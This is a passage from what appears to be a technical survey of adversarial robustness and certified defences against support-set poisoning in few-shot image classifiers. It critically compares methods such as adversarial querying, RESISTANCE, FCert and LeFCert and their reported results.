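Here p gives the predicted probabilities, D measures how far the attacked prediction is from the clean one, and the maximum is again taken over perturbations within the budget. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on stability. Goldblum and colleagues used this loss on the queries and called the result meta-TRADES.

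| Loss for R2-D2, 5-shot | Mini-ImageNet, clean / attacked | CIFAR-FS, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 57.9 / 31.5% | 69.3 / 44.8% |
| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 56.0 / 31.0% | 66.3 / 45.6% |
| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 3 | 51.5 / 32.3% | 61.4 / 46.5% |
| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 34.3 / 22.0% | 58.3 / 45.9% |

The middle setting was a poor trade on mini-ImageNet, where it raised accuracy under attack by 0.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.4. With the heaviest penalty, both accuracies collapsed on this dataset, perhaps because a network can keep the penalty low by giving nearly the same output for every input.

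### Few-shot tasks or ordinary training

Adversarial querying trains the encoder on thousands of few-shot tasks. Direct training is a simpler method that trains one classifier on attacked images from all 64 training classes, then replaces its last layer with a few-shot head and keeps the encoder frozen. Goldblum and colleagues tested this as "transfer learning" and found it weaker. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, directly trained R2-D2 reached 39.1% accuracy on clean images and 25.3% under attack, compared with 57.9% and 31.5% for adversarial querying. When the attack used 20 random starts, the directly trained model's accuracy fell to 19.8%.

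Across four learners, adversarial querying was 5 to 6 points ahead under attack on these tasks. The advantage was less consistent with one shot, and for prototypical networks it disappeared on both datasets.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash revisited direct training in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. The first of their two changes was weight averaging. During training they maintained a second copy of the encoder, and after each step they set the copy's weights to 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times the current encoder's. The copy changes smoothly and usually generalises better, and they kept it as the final encoder.

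The second change is their calibrated nearest-centroid head, which averages each support embedding with the means of the two most similar training classes. This limits how far one unusual photograph can pull the centroid, because each class mean is taken over 600 training images and is therefore stable. Before averaging, the head takes the square root of every number in the embedding, which makes the values less skewed.

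| Encoder and dataset | Adversarial querying, clean / attacked | Direct training with calibration, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mini-ImageNet | 59.3 / 32.2% | 61.3 / 33.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, mini-ImageNet | 62.4 / 33.6% | 70.1 / 35.4% |
| DenseNet-161, mini-ImageNet | 56.0 / 16.7% | 60.9 / 33.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiered-ImageNet | 66.7 / 43.7% | 68.5 / 44.6% |
| ResNet-18, CUB (bird species) | 68.4 / 37.1% | 71.5 / 44.3% |
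| ResNet-18, CIFAR-FS | 65.0 / 34.2% | 64.4 / 39.1% |

*5-shot results measured by Subramanya and Pirsiavash.*

Two of these comparisons favour direct training more than they should. Only the directly trained encoder had averaged weights, though episodic training could use averaging too. Without it, the calibrated head scored 30.4% under attack with ResNet-18 on mini-ImageNet, below the 32.2% for adversarial querying. On CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying scored 34.2%, more than ten points below the 44.8% that Goldblum and colleagues had published for R2-D2 with a different encoder. The directly trained learner also scored below that published figure.

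The results with large encoders are more convincing. Adversarial querying gained little from WideResNet and performed very badly with DenseNet, though more tuning might have helped. Subramanya and Pirsiavash call direct training easier to scale, but it was only modestly faster overall. With WideResNet-28-10, direct training took about 90 hours (250 epochs at 0.36 hours each), compared with about 100 hours for adversarial querying (60 epochs at 1.7 hours each).

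### The feature purifier

*Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also trains the encoder directly and uses a prototype head. It adds three components to adversarial training.

An auxiliary classifier predicts from an embedding whether the image was clean or attacked. The encoder learns embeddings that make this prediction possible, so they retain some information about the perturbation.

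A second component gives each training image its own weight, so that images on which the attack succeeds easily count for more:

w = 0.5 · (1 + tanh(4 − 10t/T))/2 + 0.5 · v/v_max

Here t is the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, T is the maximum number of steps (seven), v is the rise in the loss and v_max is the largest rise in the batch. The first term contributes almost its full 0.5 if the prediction changes after one step, but less than 0.02 if it changes after four.

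The third component, the feature purifier, is a small network P that corrects embeddings after the encoder f has produced them. Its loss is

‖P(f(x)) − f(x)‖² + ‖P(f(x + δ)) − f(x)‖²

up to a constant factor. The first term teaches P to leave clean embeddings alone, and the second teaches it to move an attacked embedding back to its clean position. Khan and Krawczyk's purifier for anomaly detection works on the same principle, but they trained it on a few support images with a frozen encoder. Here it learns together with the encoder from all the training classes. The auxiliary classifier may help the purifier, since a correction is possible only if attacked embeddings look different from clean ones. When testing the learner, Dong, Wang and colleagues include the purifier in the attack's gradients, so the attacker takes the defence into account.

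With a ResNet-12 encoder on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, the full method reached 64.6% clean accuracy and 50.7% under attack. Adversarial querying had nearly the same clean accuracy, 64.5%, but only 30.8% under attack. Most of that 20-point gap came from plain adversarial training with a prototype head, which scored 60.7% clean and 47.4% under attack in the same experiments without the new components. The new components helped more with one shot, where they raised accuracy under attack from 29.1% to 35.2% and clean accuracy from 40.6% to 45.8%.

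Dong, Wang and colleagues argue that episodic training overfits to the training classes, and they tested this by evaluating on a different dataset. Their encoder, trained on mini-ImageNet and without the purifier, reached 52.7% accuracy under attack on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, compared with 37.3% for adversarial querying. Without the auxiliary classifier, its accuracy was almost six points lower. In a follow-up study two years later, the full method scored 45.2% on the same test, close to its original result without the classifier. The advantage over adversarial querying therefore held up better than the gain from the classifier.

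### Are the results comparable?

All three teams used a budget of 8/255, with seven PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. Yet adversarial training without additions gave them very different results on 5-shot mini-ImageNet.

| Source | Encoder and head | Direct training, clean / attacked | Adversarial querying, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Prototypical network's own encoder, prototypes | 31.1 / 22.3% | 52.0 / 28.0% |
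| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-12, SVM | 50.2 / 22.5% | 60.7 / 28.1% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18, linear | 59.3 / 28.0% | 59.3 / 32.2% |
| Dong, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-12, prototypes | 60.7 / 47.4% | 64.5 / 30.8% |

Adversarial querying scored between 28% and 32% under attack in every study, while direct training ranged from 22% to 47%. A weaker attack in the last study would probably have raised both scores, so the difference more likely comes from how each team trained the direct encoder. The low clean accuracies in the first row suggest that the baseline was poor. Subramanya and Pirsiavash also trained for 250 epochs, while Dong, Wang and colleagues stopped at 100 and cut the learning rate twice. Overfitting to attacked training images could explain part of the gap, but no one appears to have varied the schedule alone.

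Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in the follow-up study, *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity and Class Concept Learners*. They trained encoders of the same design episodically and directly, both with a TRADES-style loss, and tested them with AutoAttack on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks. With ResNet-18, episodic training gave 68.6% accuracy on clean images and 45.7% under attack, while direct training gave 66.2% and 48.8%. With the larger ResNet-34, episodic training gave 72.4% and 49.9%, and direct training gave 69.9% and 53.6%.

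On this evidence, an encoder doesn't need to be trained on few-shot tasks to be robust. Episodic training is slightly better on clean images, and direct training is slightly better under attack. Both differences are much smaller than the effect of the training recipe in the table above.

### RESISTANCE

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training differ because an episodically trained encoder learns similarity, while a directly trained one learns class concepts. In episodic training, the encoder learns whether a query resembles one of a few prototypes, and no class has a permanent label. In direct training, it has a fixed output for each of the 64 training classes.

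In the paper's plots, a similarity learner often splits one class into several clusters, some of which overlap another class. Even a weak attack can push queries near an overlap across a class boundary. A class-concept learner forms one distinct cluster per class with clearer gaps between them, so pushing an image across a boundary takes a stronger attack. One possible reason is that any given pair of classes appears together in only about 0.5% of 5-way episodes drawn from 64 classes, whereas a direct classifier has to separate every pair throughout training.

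This also affects what each learner gains from adversarial training. The similarity learner mainly strengthens boundaries that weak attacks already cross, while the class-concept learner strengthens those that only larger perturbations reach. The ResNet results fit this account, since the similarity learner has higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy at 8/255. The cluster plots are weaker evidence, because classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be separate in the embedding space.

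RESISTANCE, their method, trains one network of each kind on the same images and merges their weights. If θₛ holds the similarity learner's weights and θ_c the class-concept learner's, a third set θᵤ follows their average:

θᵤ ← 0.99 θᵤ + 0.01 (0.5 θₛ + 0.5 θ_c)

At each step, RESISTANCE moves each merged weight 1% of the way towards the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. If those weights are 0.2 and 0.6, the merged weight moves towards 0.4. Averaging two separately trained networks usually fails, because a feature in one has no counterpart at the same place in the other. From epoch 40, RESISTANCE therefore copies the merged weights into both networks every ten steps to keep them close enough to average. Testing uses only the merged encoder and a logistic regression fitted to the support embeddings.

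Two other components coordinate the attacks and the learning rates. PGD normally starts from random noise, but here it starts from a perturbation shared by all images of a class. Training updates this perturbation to push embeddings away from their class mean in all three networks, so both learners train on related attacks. To prevent one learner from dominating, RESISTANCE also compares how much an attack changes each learner's predictions. If the class-concept learner's predictions change twice as much as the similarity learner's, it cuts the similarity learner's learning rate by a third so that the class-concept learner can catch up.

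The next table compares methods with a ResNet-12 encoder on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. R-MAML is a 2021 method that combines MAML with adversarial training.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.5% | 30.8% | 25.7% | not given |
| R-MAML | 62.8% | 45.8% | 36.1% | 15.6 h |
| Dong, Wang and colleagues | 64.6% | 50.7% | 47.6% | 10.7 h |
| RESISTANCE | 68.8% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 16.9 h |
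| RESISTANCE, one-step attack | 68.4% | not given | 50.4% | 5.3 h |

Under AutoAttack, R-MAML scored almost ten points lower than under PGD, and the two strongest methods about three points lower, so R-MAML was further behind them than the PGD results suggested. RESISTANCE improved on the earlier direct method more in clean accuracy than in robustness. Its clean accuracy was still about nine points below the 78.1% of an ordinary MetaOptNet, but adversarial querying lowered MetaOptNet's clean accuracy by 17 points. In the last row, replacing multi-step PGD with N-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from added noise, cut training time by more than two-thirds and barely changed accuracy.

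On CIFAR-FS, a class-concept learner alone reached 60.2% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under AutoAttack. Merging it with a similarity learner raised these to 68.1% and 53.1%. Adding the shared starting perturbations and balanced learning rates, which completes RESISTANCE, raised them to 74.8% and 58.8%.

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues also merged two networks of the same kind, to check that the benefit didn't come just from training two networks. Under AutoAttack, two similarity learners reached 46.3% and two class-concept learners 51.2%, compared with 58.8% for the mixed pair. This comparison is fair only if the same-kind pairs also had the shared perturbations and balanced learning rates. If they didn't, the figure to use for the mixed pair is 53.1%, which is only about two points above two class-concept learners.

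### Few examples of a new attack

The methods above prepare an encoder for new classes and assume that the defender can generate as many attacked images as training requires. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, and call it few-shot continual adversarial training. The classes stay the same, but new kinds of attack keep appearing and the defender has only a few examples of each, so "few-shot" refers to the attacks. The experiments don't test whether the encoder can handle unfamiliar classes.

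The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases what a network learned earlier. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports that networks adversarially trained on two or three attacks in sequence forgot the earlier ones, and forgot more when the harder attacks came first. With only a few examples of each attack, the network can also overfit the latest ones.

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) trains an initial defence against one attack, such as PGD, then adapts it in stages using a few examples of each new attack. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses MAML to train a network to adapt to attacks, with each task combining an attack method and a surrogate model. The network identifies how a radio signal was modulated rather than classifying images.

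Wang and colleagues combine three components:

- *An adversarial margin loss* pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, which leaves more room for later attacks. As with any margin, this helps only if the encoder doesn't stretch small image changes by the same factor.
- *Prototype replay* fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, to the features of attacked images. In later stages the network trains on artificial features drawn from these clouds, so it can rehearse old attacks without storing the images.
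- *A balanced loss* keeps the newest attack from dominating the update.

The baselines include PGD-AT, which is plain adversarial training, and SSEAT, the strongest baseline in most of the tests. The supplementary materials for *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (2026) give results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After five attacks in sequence, ending with PGD, the new method had a clean accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 51.1% for SSEAT and 46.9% for PGD-AT. Against the individual attacks, it scored 30.5% to 41.1%, compared with 25.9% to 36.3% for SSEAT.

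A longer sequence of ten attacks was harder. With ten examples per class, final accuracy was 50.3% on clean images and 25% to 28% under attack, compared with 40.2% and 20% to 23% for SSEAT.

Part of the method's advantage comes from starting with a better network. When the baselines started from the same pretrained model, its lead over SSEAT was 1.7 to 3.8 points under attack, though it remained 11 points on clean images. The method used only 0.1% less total computation than SSEAT.

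The robust accuracies are doubtful. In one test on ImageNet, the method scored 24.1% against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 51.0% when the budget was 16/255. A larger budget can't make a working attack weaker, because it includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows. Accuracy also rose from 24.1% to 27.7% when the attack took 50 steps instead of 20, so swapped budget labels can't be the whole explanation. The baselines show the same pattern, so the problem is probably in the attacks or the reporting. Until someone repeats the tests with new attacks computed on each trained network, the gain in clean accuracy is better supported than the gain in robustness.

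## Classification rules that tolerate tampered examples

A robustly trained encoder limits how far small pixel changes can move an embedding. It gives no protection when an attacker replaces a support image or changes its label, because the embedding is in the wrong place for its label even without any perturbation. The classification head has to tolerate the bad example instead.

The prototype rule is vulnerable to tampering because a single value can shift a mean by any amount. Suppose the support embeddings of one class are the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean and median are both 10, and so is their trimmed mean, which here is the average of the three values left after dropping the smallest and largest. An attacker then replaces the values with 1,000 one at a time, starting with the smallest.

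| Values altered | Sorted values | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 9, 10, 11, 12, 1000 | 208.4 | 11 | 11 |
| Two | 10, 11, 12, 1000, 1000 | 406.6 | 341 | 12 |
| Three | 11, 12, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 604.6 | 670.7 | 1000 |

The trimmed mean resists tampering as long as the attacker alters no more values than are dropped from each end, and the median does so as long as most values are clean. Both are less precise than the ordinary mean when there is no attack. For five values drawn from a bell curve, the trimmed mean's variance is about 14% higher than the mean's, and the median's is about 43% higher.

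### Trimming distances

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there is no obvious smallest or largest one to drop. The classification rule in *FCert* sorts distances instead. It leaves the encoder frozen and handles each query as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the query's embedding to every support embedding, usually as a squared Euclidean distance.
2. Within each class, sort the K distances and discard the K′ smallest and the K′ largest.
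3. Average the remaining K − 2K′ distances to get the class's robust distance R.
4. Predict the class with the smallest R.

Discarding large distances protects the correct class from an example that the attacker has moved far away. Discarding small ones protects against a feature collision, in which the attacker places an example of the wrong class very close to the query. By default K′ is as large as possible, which leaves only the middle distance when K is odd and the middle two when K is even.

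Without trimming, this rule would differ from the prototype rule only by penalizing widely scattered classes. This is because the average squared distance from a query to a class's examples equals the squared distance from the query to their prototype plus the average squared distance of the examples from that prototype.

### The certified poisoning size

Trimming also makes it possible to prove that a prediction is safe. The attacker in this proof knows the encoder, the rule and the whole support set, and can replace the images and labels of chosen examples with anything, as long as each class still has K examples. The certified poisoning size is the largest number T of altered examples for which no such attack changes the prediction. T counts the altered examples in each class for an individual attack, and the total across all classes for a group attack.

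The proof finds the highest and lowest value that R can take. With the distances in ascending order, R is the average of those in positions K′ + 1 to K − K′. The attacker can raise R most by taking the T nearest examples and moving them beyond all the others. The clean distances then each drop T places in the order, so R becomes the average of the original distances in positions

K′ + 1 + T to K − K′ + T

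Moving the T farthest examples onto the query gives the lowest value of R, the average of the distances in positions K′ + 1 − T to K − K′ − T. If the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and K′ is 1, R is 3, and altering one example can raise it to 4 or lower it to 2. These limits hold only if T is at most K′. If T is larger, the average includes at least one distance chosen by the attacker, so R can grow without limit.

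A prediction is certified if the highest R of the predicted class is still below the lowest R of every other class. In a group attack, this must be true for every way of dividing the T alterations between the predicted class and a rival.

The following 2-way 3-shot example uses invented distances. The query is a dog, and K′ is 1, so R is the middle distance.

| Altered in each class | Distances to dog examples | Distances to cat examples | R, dog and cat | Prediction |
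|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 8 | 2 and 6 | Dog |
| One | 2, 3, 1000 | 0, 5, 6 | 3 and 5 | Dog |
| Two | 3, 1000, 1000 | 0, 0, 5 | 1000 and 0 | Cat |

The certified poisoning size is 1 for an individual attack. If the rule had averaged all three distances, one altered example in each class would have made the average 335 for dogs and about 3.7 for cats, and the rule would have wrongly classified the query as a cat.

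If the nearest cat is at 2.5 instead of 5, one alteration in each class can raise R for dogs to 3 and lower R for cats to 2.5, so the prediction is no longer certified against an individual attack. It is still certified against a group attack with one alteration, because the attacker can alter only one of the two classes. Altering a dog gives at most 3 for dogs against 6 for cats, and altering a cat gives 2 for dogs against at least 2.5 for cats, so R remains lower for dogs in both cases.

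The bound is tight: an attack with one more alteration than the certified number can change the prediction or at least force a tie. In this example, the attacker can do so without optimisation. Replacing the nearest dog with a copy of the farthest one gives distances of 2, 3 and 3. Replacing the farthest cat with a copy of the nearest one gives 2.5, 2.5 and 6. The query is then classified as a cat. No proof could therefore certify more alterations for this rule against an attacker with the same freedom, though an attacker restricted to faint pixel changes might need more.

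Users may not know whether their support set is already poisoned, but the certificate is still useful. If an attacker changed T examples, changing them back would restore the clean set. So if a prediction is certified for T alterations of the user's set, the clean set would have given the same prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker has altered neither the encoder nor the query.

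### What FCert certifies in practice

Certified accuracy at T is the share of queries that the learner classifies correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least T. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size T.

*FCert* reports tests on CUB, CIFAR-FS and Tiered-ImageNet with CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders. Without an attack, the trimmed rule was about as accurate as prototypes or a linear classifier. It added almost no computation, taking 0.36 milliseconds per query with CLIP on CUB, compared with 0.34 for prototypes. Because it needs only embeddings, it also worked on news posts with commercial text models from Google and OpenAI.

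Under an actual attack, accuracy fell sharply once there were more altered examples than trimming could remove. On 15-way 15-shot CUB tasks with K′ set to 5, which let trimming remove up to five altered examples per class, accuracy was 98.0% with no altered examples, 97.4% with two per class and 94.0% with four. It fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* compares the certified accuracy of FCert on CLIP embeddings with that of two voting methods, in 5-way 10-shot tasks under a group attack. In k-nearest neighbours, the support examples closest to the query vote for their classes. DPA divides the support set into separate groups, fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote, so T altered examples can change at most T votes. LeFCert, in the last row, extends FCert by also using the class names.

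| Rule | CIFAR-FS | Tiered-ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 80 / 76 / 48% | 82 / 76 / 56% | 86 / 78 / 46% |
| DPA | 88 / 86 / 60% | 88 / 82 / 66% | 94 / 92 / 66% |
| FCert | 88 / 84 / 72% | 92 / 88 / 70% | 96 / 88 / 66% |
| LeFCert | 98 / 98 / 96% | 98 / 96 / 92% | 96 / 94 / 84% |

*Clean accuracy, then certified accuracy with one and three altered examples.*

All four rules fell to zero with five altered examples. With ten shots, FCert trims at most four distances from each end before averaging the rest, so an attacker who alters five examples of one class can always get an altered distance into the average.

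Each figure is based on only 50 queries (ten episodes with one query from each of five classes), so a single query changes it by two percentage points. FCert leads DPA by 12 points on CIFAR-FS with three alterations, but on CUB the two tie at 66%, and DPA is ahead by two queries with one alteration. These results are weaker than those from FCert's own experiments, in which it beat every earlier certified method. FCert may still have an advantage in principle, since a vote from an example or a small classifier records only the favoured class, while a distance also measures how strongly that class is favoured.

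### Adding the class name

An attacker who tampers with the support images leaves the class names alone. An image-text model such as CLIP can embed a phrase like "A photo of a dog" in the same space as the images, which gives the learner a reference point the attacker can't move. LeFCert adds this to the trimmed distances. Its score for a class is

R = Σ pᵢ + λ · q · d(f(x), t)

and the lowest score wins. Here the pᵢ are the distances from the query to the support images that remain after trimming, t is the embedding of the class name, and d(f(x), t) is the query's distance from it. The weight q is a trimmed average of the distances from the support images to the class name, and λ sets the overall influence of the text. Setting λ to 0 gives FCert again. The attacker can change both the pᵢ and q, but the same sliding calculation limits each of them.

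In the example with the nearest cat at 2.5, altering one example in each class could raise R for dogs to 3 and lower R for cats to 2.5. Suppose that λ is 1, that every support image is at a distance of 1 from its class name, and that the query is at 1 from "dog" and 3 from "cat". The text then adds 1 to the dog score and 3 to the cat score. The dog score can now be at most 4 and the cat score at least 5.5, so the prediction is certified again.

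The stated purpose of q is to give the text more influence when the support images lie close to their class name. It does this in the first version of the score, which uses similarities. The final version uses distances, so q is larger and the text has more influence when the images lie far from the name. The certificate is unaffected because the limits follow from the formula, but the stated purpose of q no longer explains why the method works.

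With three altered examples, LeFCert's certified accuracy was higher than FCert's by 24 points on CIFAR-FS, 22 points on Tiered-ImageNet and 18 points on CUB. The paper reports the first two gains as relative increases of 33% and 31%. Better clean accuracy accounts for part of the gain on the first two datasets but not on CUB, where both rules had 96% clean accuracy. LeFCert also helped on citation networks, where the inputs are publications and their links, and a graph-text model replaces CLIP. On CiteSeer, one of these networks, LeFCert certified 49% of predictions with three altered examples, compared with 19% for FCert.

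The comparison leaves out an important baseline, a classifier that uses only the class names. It ignores the support set, so poisoning can't affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy even when the attacker alters every example. Modern image-text encoders can be very accurate this way, as PE-Core-L was in the experiments by Bensaid and colleagues. LeFCert's advantage over FCert shows that the text helps, but not that poisoned support images are worth keeping once the text is available. Support images matter most for classes that are hard to describe or whose names the text encoder hasn't learned.

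### Other limits on the attacker

LeFCert has three variants, which use more realistic assumptions about the attacker to certify more predictions.

LeFCert-L assumes that the attacker can alter T images, each by a Euclidean distance of at most r. It averages the encoder's output over noisy copies of each image, which limits how far such a change can move the embedding. In the experiments this limit was about 0.08, for embeddings of length 1. Because of this limit, the rule can sometimes certify a prediction even when most of a class's images are altered. The noise makes the encoder less accurate, so LeFCert-LD first removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

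On Tiered-ImageNet, LeFCert-LD had a clean accuracy of 96% and certified 62% of predictions with five altered images, 48% with seven and 28% with nine, while the ordinary version certified none. But with three altered images it certified only 74%, compared with 92% for the ordinary version, whose guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces those images entirely. On CIFAR-FS the denoising seems to have hurt clean accuracy, which was 68% with it and 76% without. The diffusion model also takes a lot of computation, so ten episodes on Tiered-ImageNet took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for ordinary LeFCert.

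The permitted change is also tiny, with r set to 0.1 in the experiments. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of this length evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image alters each value by about 0.07 of a brightness level. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a change of length 12.2, more than 100 times as large. The published support attacks were therefore far outside this guarantee.

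LeFCert-C changes only how predictions are counted. An ordinary certificate is computed for each query separately, using the support-set poisoning that is worst for that query, but a real attacker has to choose one poisoned set for all queries. Suppose an attacker can alter two examples, and one query is vulnerable only if both are dogs while another is vulnerable only if both are cats. Separate certificates would count both queries as failures, though the attacker can make only one fail. LeFCert-C checks every way of dividing the alterations among the classes and counts how many queries could fail in the worst case.

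In a test with one support set and 100 queries per class, this raised certified accuracy with four altered examples from 71% to 85% on Tiered-ImageNet and from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS. FCert's certified accuracy was 49% and 37%, respectively. The collective guarantee gives only the number of predictions that must survive, not which ones.

### Detecting a support set that is altered throughout

Trimming fails when an attacker alters most of a class, which is realistic because support sets are small. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who perturbs all five support images of one class so that the learner no longer recognises new images of that class. Tan, Chong and colleagues try to detect the tampered set before anyone uses it, and they tested the method more widely in *Towards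 A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers Against Adversarial Support* (2021).

Holding out one of the five support images and checking whether the learner classifies it correctly from the other four does not reveal tampering. The attack moves all five images in a similar way, so the poisoned examples resemble one another more than real ones do. On mini-ImageNet, a prototypical network classified 67.9% of held-out images correctly when the support set was clean and 99.9% when it was tampered with.

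The self-similarity filter exploits the fact that adversarial perturbations are often delicate:

1. Split the K support images of a class at random into K − 1 auxiliary support images and one auxiliary query.
2. Run the learner on this small task and record its class scores for the auxiliary query.
3. Pass the auxiliary support images, but not the query, through a filter r that removes fine detail, and record the scores again.
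4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the support set if the total exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, with h for the learner's scores, S for the auxiliary support images and q for the auxiliary query, the total is

U = ‖h(r(S), q) − h(S, q)‖₁

Filtering should barely change a clean image, so U stays small. On a tampered set, the filter partly undoes the perturbation and moves the four images back towards their real class. The held-out image is still displaced, so it no longer matches them.

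The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues trained it to preserve the image's embedding as well as its pixels, using only clean images from the training classes. An autoencoder trained on pixels alone did poorly. They also tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, and later tested several other filters. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a tampered set gets a higher U than a clean one.

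| Filter | Relation network | Cross-attention network | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9 / 97.9% | 99.9 / 99.9% | 99.9 / 97.3% |
| Median | 99.8 / 93.6% | 99.5 / 96.3% | 99.8 / 94.5% |
| Random noise | 76.5 / 45.5% | 65.7 / 0.7% | 99.8 / 90.2% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 41.5 / 29.7% | 93.8 / 99.9% | 35.7 / 42.2% |

*Detection on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, first for PGD with a budget of 12/255 and then for a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that succeeds.*

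Detection depends heavily on the choice of filter. A figure close to 0%, such as the 0.7% for random noise, means that clean sets almost always looked more suspicious than tampered ones. Reversing the threshold would make detection excellent, but a defender wouldn't know beforehand when to reverse it. Using the raw scores also matters, because filtering often shifted them without changing the predicted class. With the autoencoder and the relation network, checking only whether the predicted class was wrong after filtering scored 45.1% against PGD on this measure.

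Even an excellent detector can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. One threshold that Tan and colleagues suggest wrongly flags 5% of clean sets. If one set in 1,000 is poisoned, that threshold produces about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

The filter and FCert have opposite strengths. The filter detected tampering less reliably when the attacker altered only one of the five images, partly because that image may be the one held out, in which case filtering the others does little. FCert's trimming handles a single bad example easily. A user could run the filter-based detector first and then classify with trimmed distances, though the detector needs at least two examples per class.

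### Could an attacker avoid the filter?

Tan and colleagues call their detector attack-agnostic because it needs no attacked images for training. Its high scores come from non-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the few-shot learner but takes no account of the detector. Neither the label nor the scores show that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

An informed attacker would probably keep the same goal and add a penalty on U:

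maximise L(f(x, g(S + δ)), y) − μ · U(S + δ) over δ

The autoencoder is an ordinary network, so the attacker can pass gradients through it and average U over all five splits to account for the random choice. The attacker would aim for a perturbation that persists after filtering, so that the filtered images stay displaced along with the held-out one. This may require larger pixel changes or do less damage, but nothing in the detector rules it out. Finding out how much the filter hinders an attacker would require running this attack and measuring detection and query accuracy together.

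An attacker may not need to perturb any images. Agarwal and colleagues found unaltered, correctly labelled support images that reduced accuracy almost as much as an attack. Filtering should barely affect such images, since they contain no adversarial pattern to remove. Someone who can choose which real photographs enter the support set could therefore do serious harm without raising U. FCert's certificate covers this case if the bad examples are few enough, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker produced them.

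### Comparing distributions instead of points

A different approach represents each class as a distribution of embeddings and changes how the learner measures distance. Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, use the Hellinger distance, which depends on how much two distributions p and q overlap:

D² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance m apart, the formula becomes

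D² = 1 − exp(−m² / 8σ²)

D² is 0.39 when the means are 2σ apart, 0.86 at 4σ, and practically at its upper limit of 1 at 100σ. Lee and colleagues argue that this limit makes training more stable and helps the model cope with outliers. They prefer this measure to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and changes if the two distributions are swapped.

A bounded distance doesn't necessarily protect a class from a tampered example. If the learner estimates the class's mean by ordinary averaging, one extreme embedding can still move that mean far away. Every query would then be at a distance of almost 1 from the class, and the learner would stop choosing it. Preventing this would require a robust estimate of the mean, as in the trimmed examples, or an encoder that never produces such an embedding.

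The mathematical argument for the training objective also has a gap. To relate the Hellinger distance to the usual objective for such models, Lee and colleagues move a logarithm inside an integral, which is not valid in general. For example, the logarithm of the average of 1 and 9 is 1.61, while the average of their logarithms is 1.10. The method may still work well, but the derivation doesn't show that it optimises the claimed bound.

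Its robustness claim is also hard to compare with others. Lee and colleagues report resilience to adversarial perturbations up to ε = 0.30. The attack is FGSM, which takes a single step, and their formula applies that step to feature maps inside the network:

ψ̃ = ψ + ε · sign(∇L)

where ψ is the output of the network's attention layers and ∇L is the gradient with respect to it. An ε of 0.30 is then a change in activations, and it has no fixed equivalent in brightness levels. If it did refer to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 76.5/255, nearly ten times the usual budget.

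Accuracy fell gradually from 88.1% at ε = 0.05 to 78.0% at 0.10, 73.9% at 0.15 and 68.6% at 0.25. A loss of almost 20 points is hard to describe as maintaining accuracy. Accuracy was 84.0% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30 added to the images.

Both tests favour the model because it was trained on the same kinds of disturbance, FGSM perturbations and Gaussian noise. FGSM is also a weaker attack than PGD. The results are therefore better evidence that the model tolerates mild disturbance than that it resists an attacker. Showing resistance would require testing it against a PGD attack on the pixels with a stated budget and, separately, against the replacement of some support images.

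## Guarantees against perturbed queries

FCert's certificates cover altered support examples. A certificate for an altered query bounds how far a small image change can move the embedding, then compares this bound with the margin. If the embedding function has Lipschitz constant L and the margin is m, no image change smaller than m/L can change the prediction, so m/L is the certified radius.

A simple formula gives the margin of a prototype classifier. Finding a value of L that holds in every direction is harder, and there are two main approaches. One is to average the embedding over random noise, which limits L for any encoder. The other is to train the encoder to stretch distances as little as possible.

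### Averaging the embedding over noise

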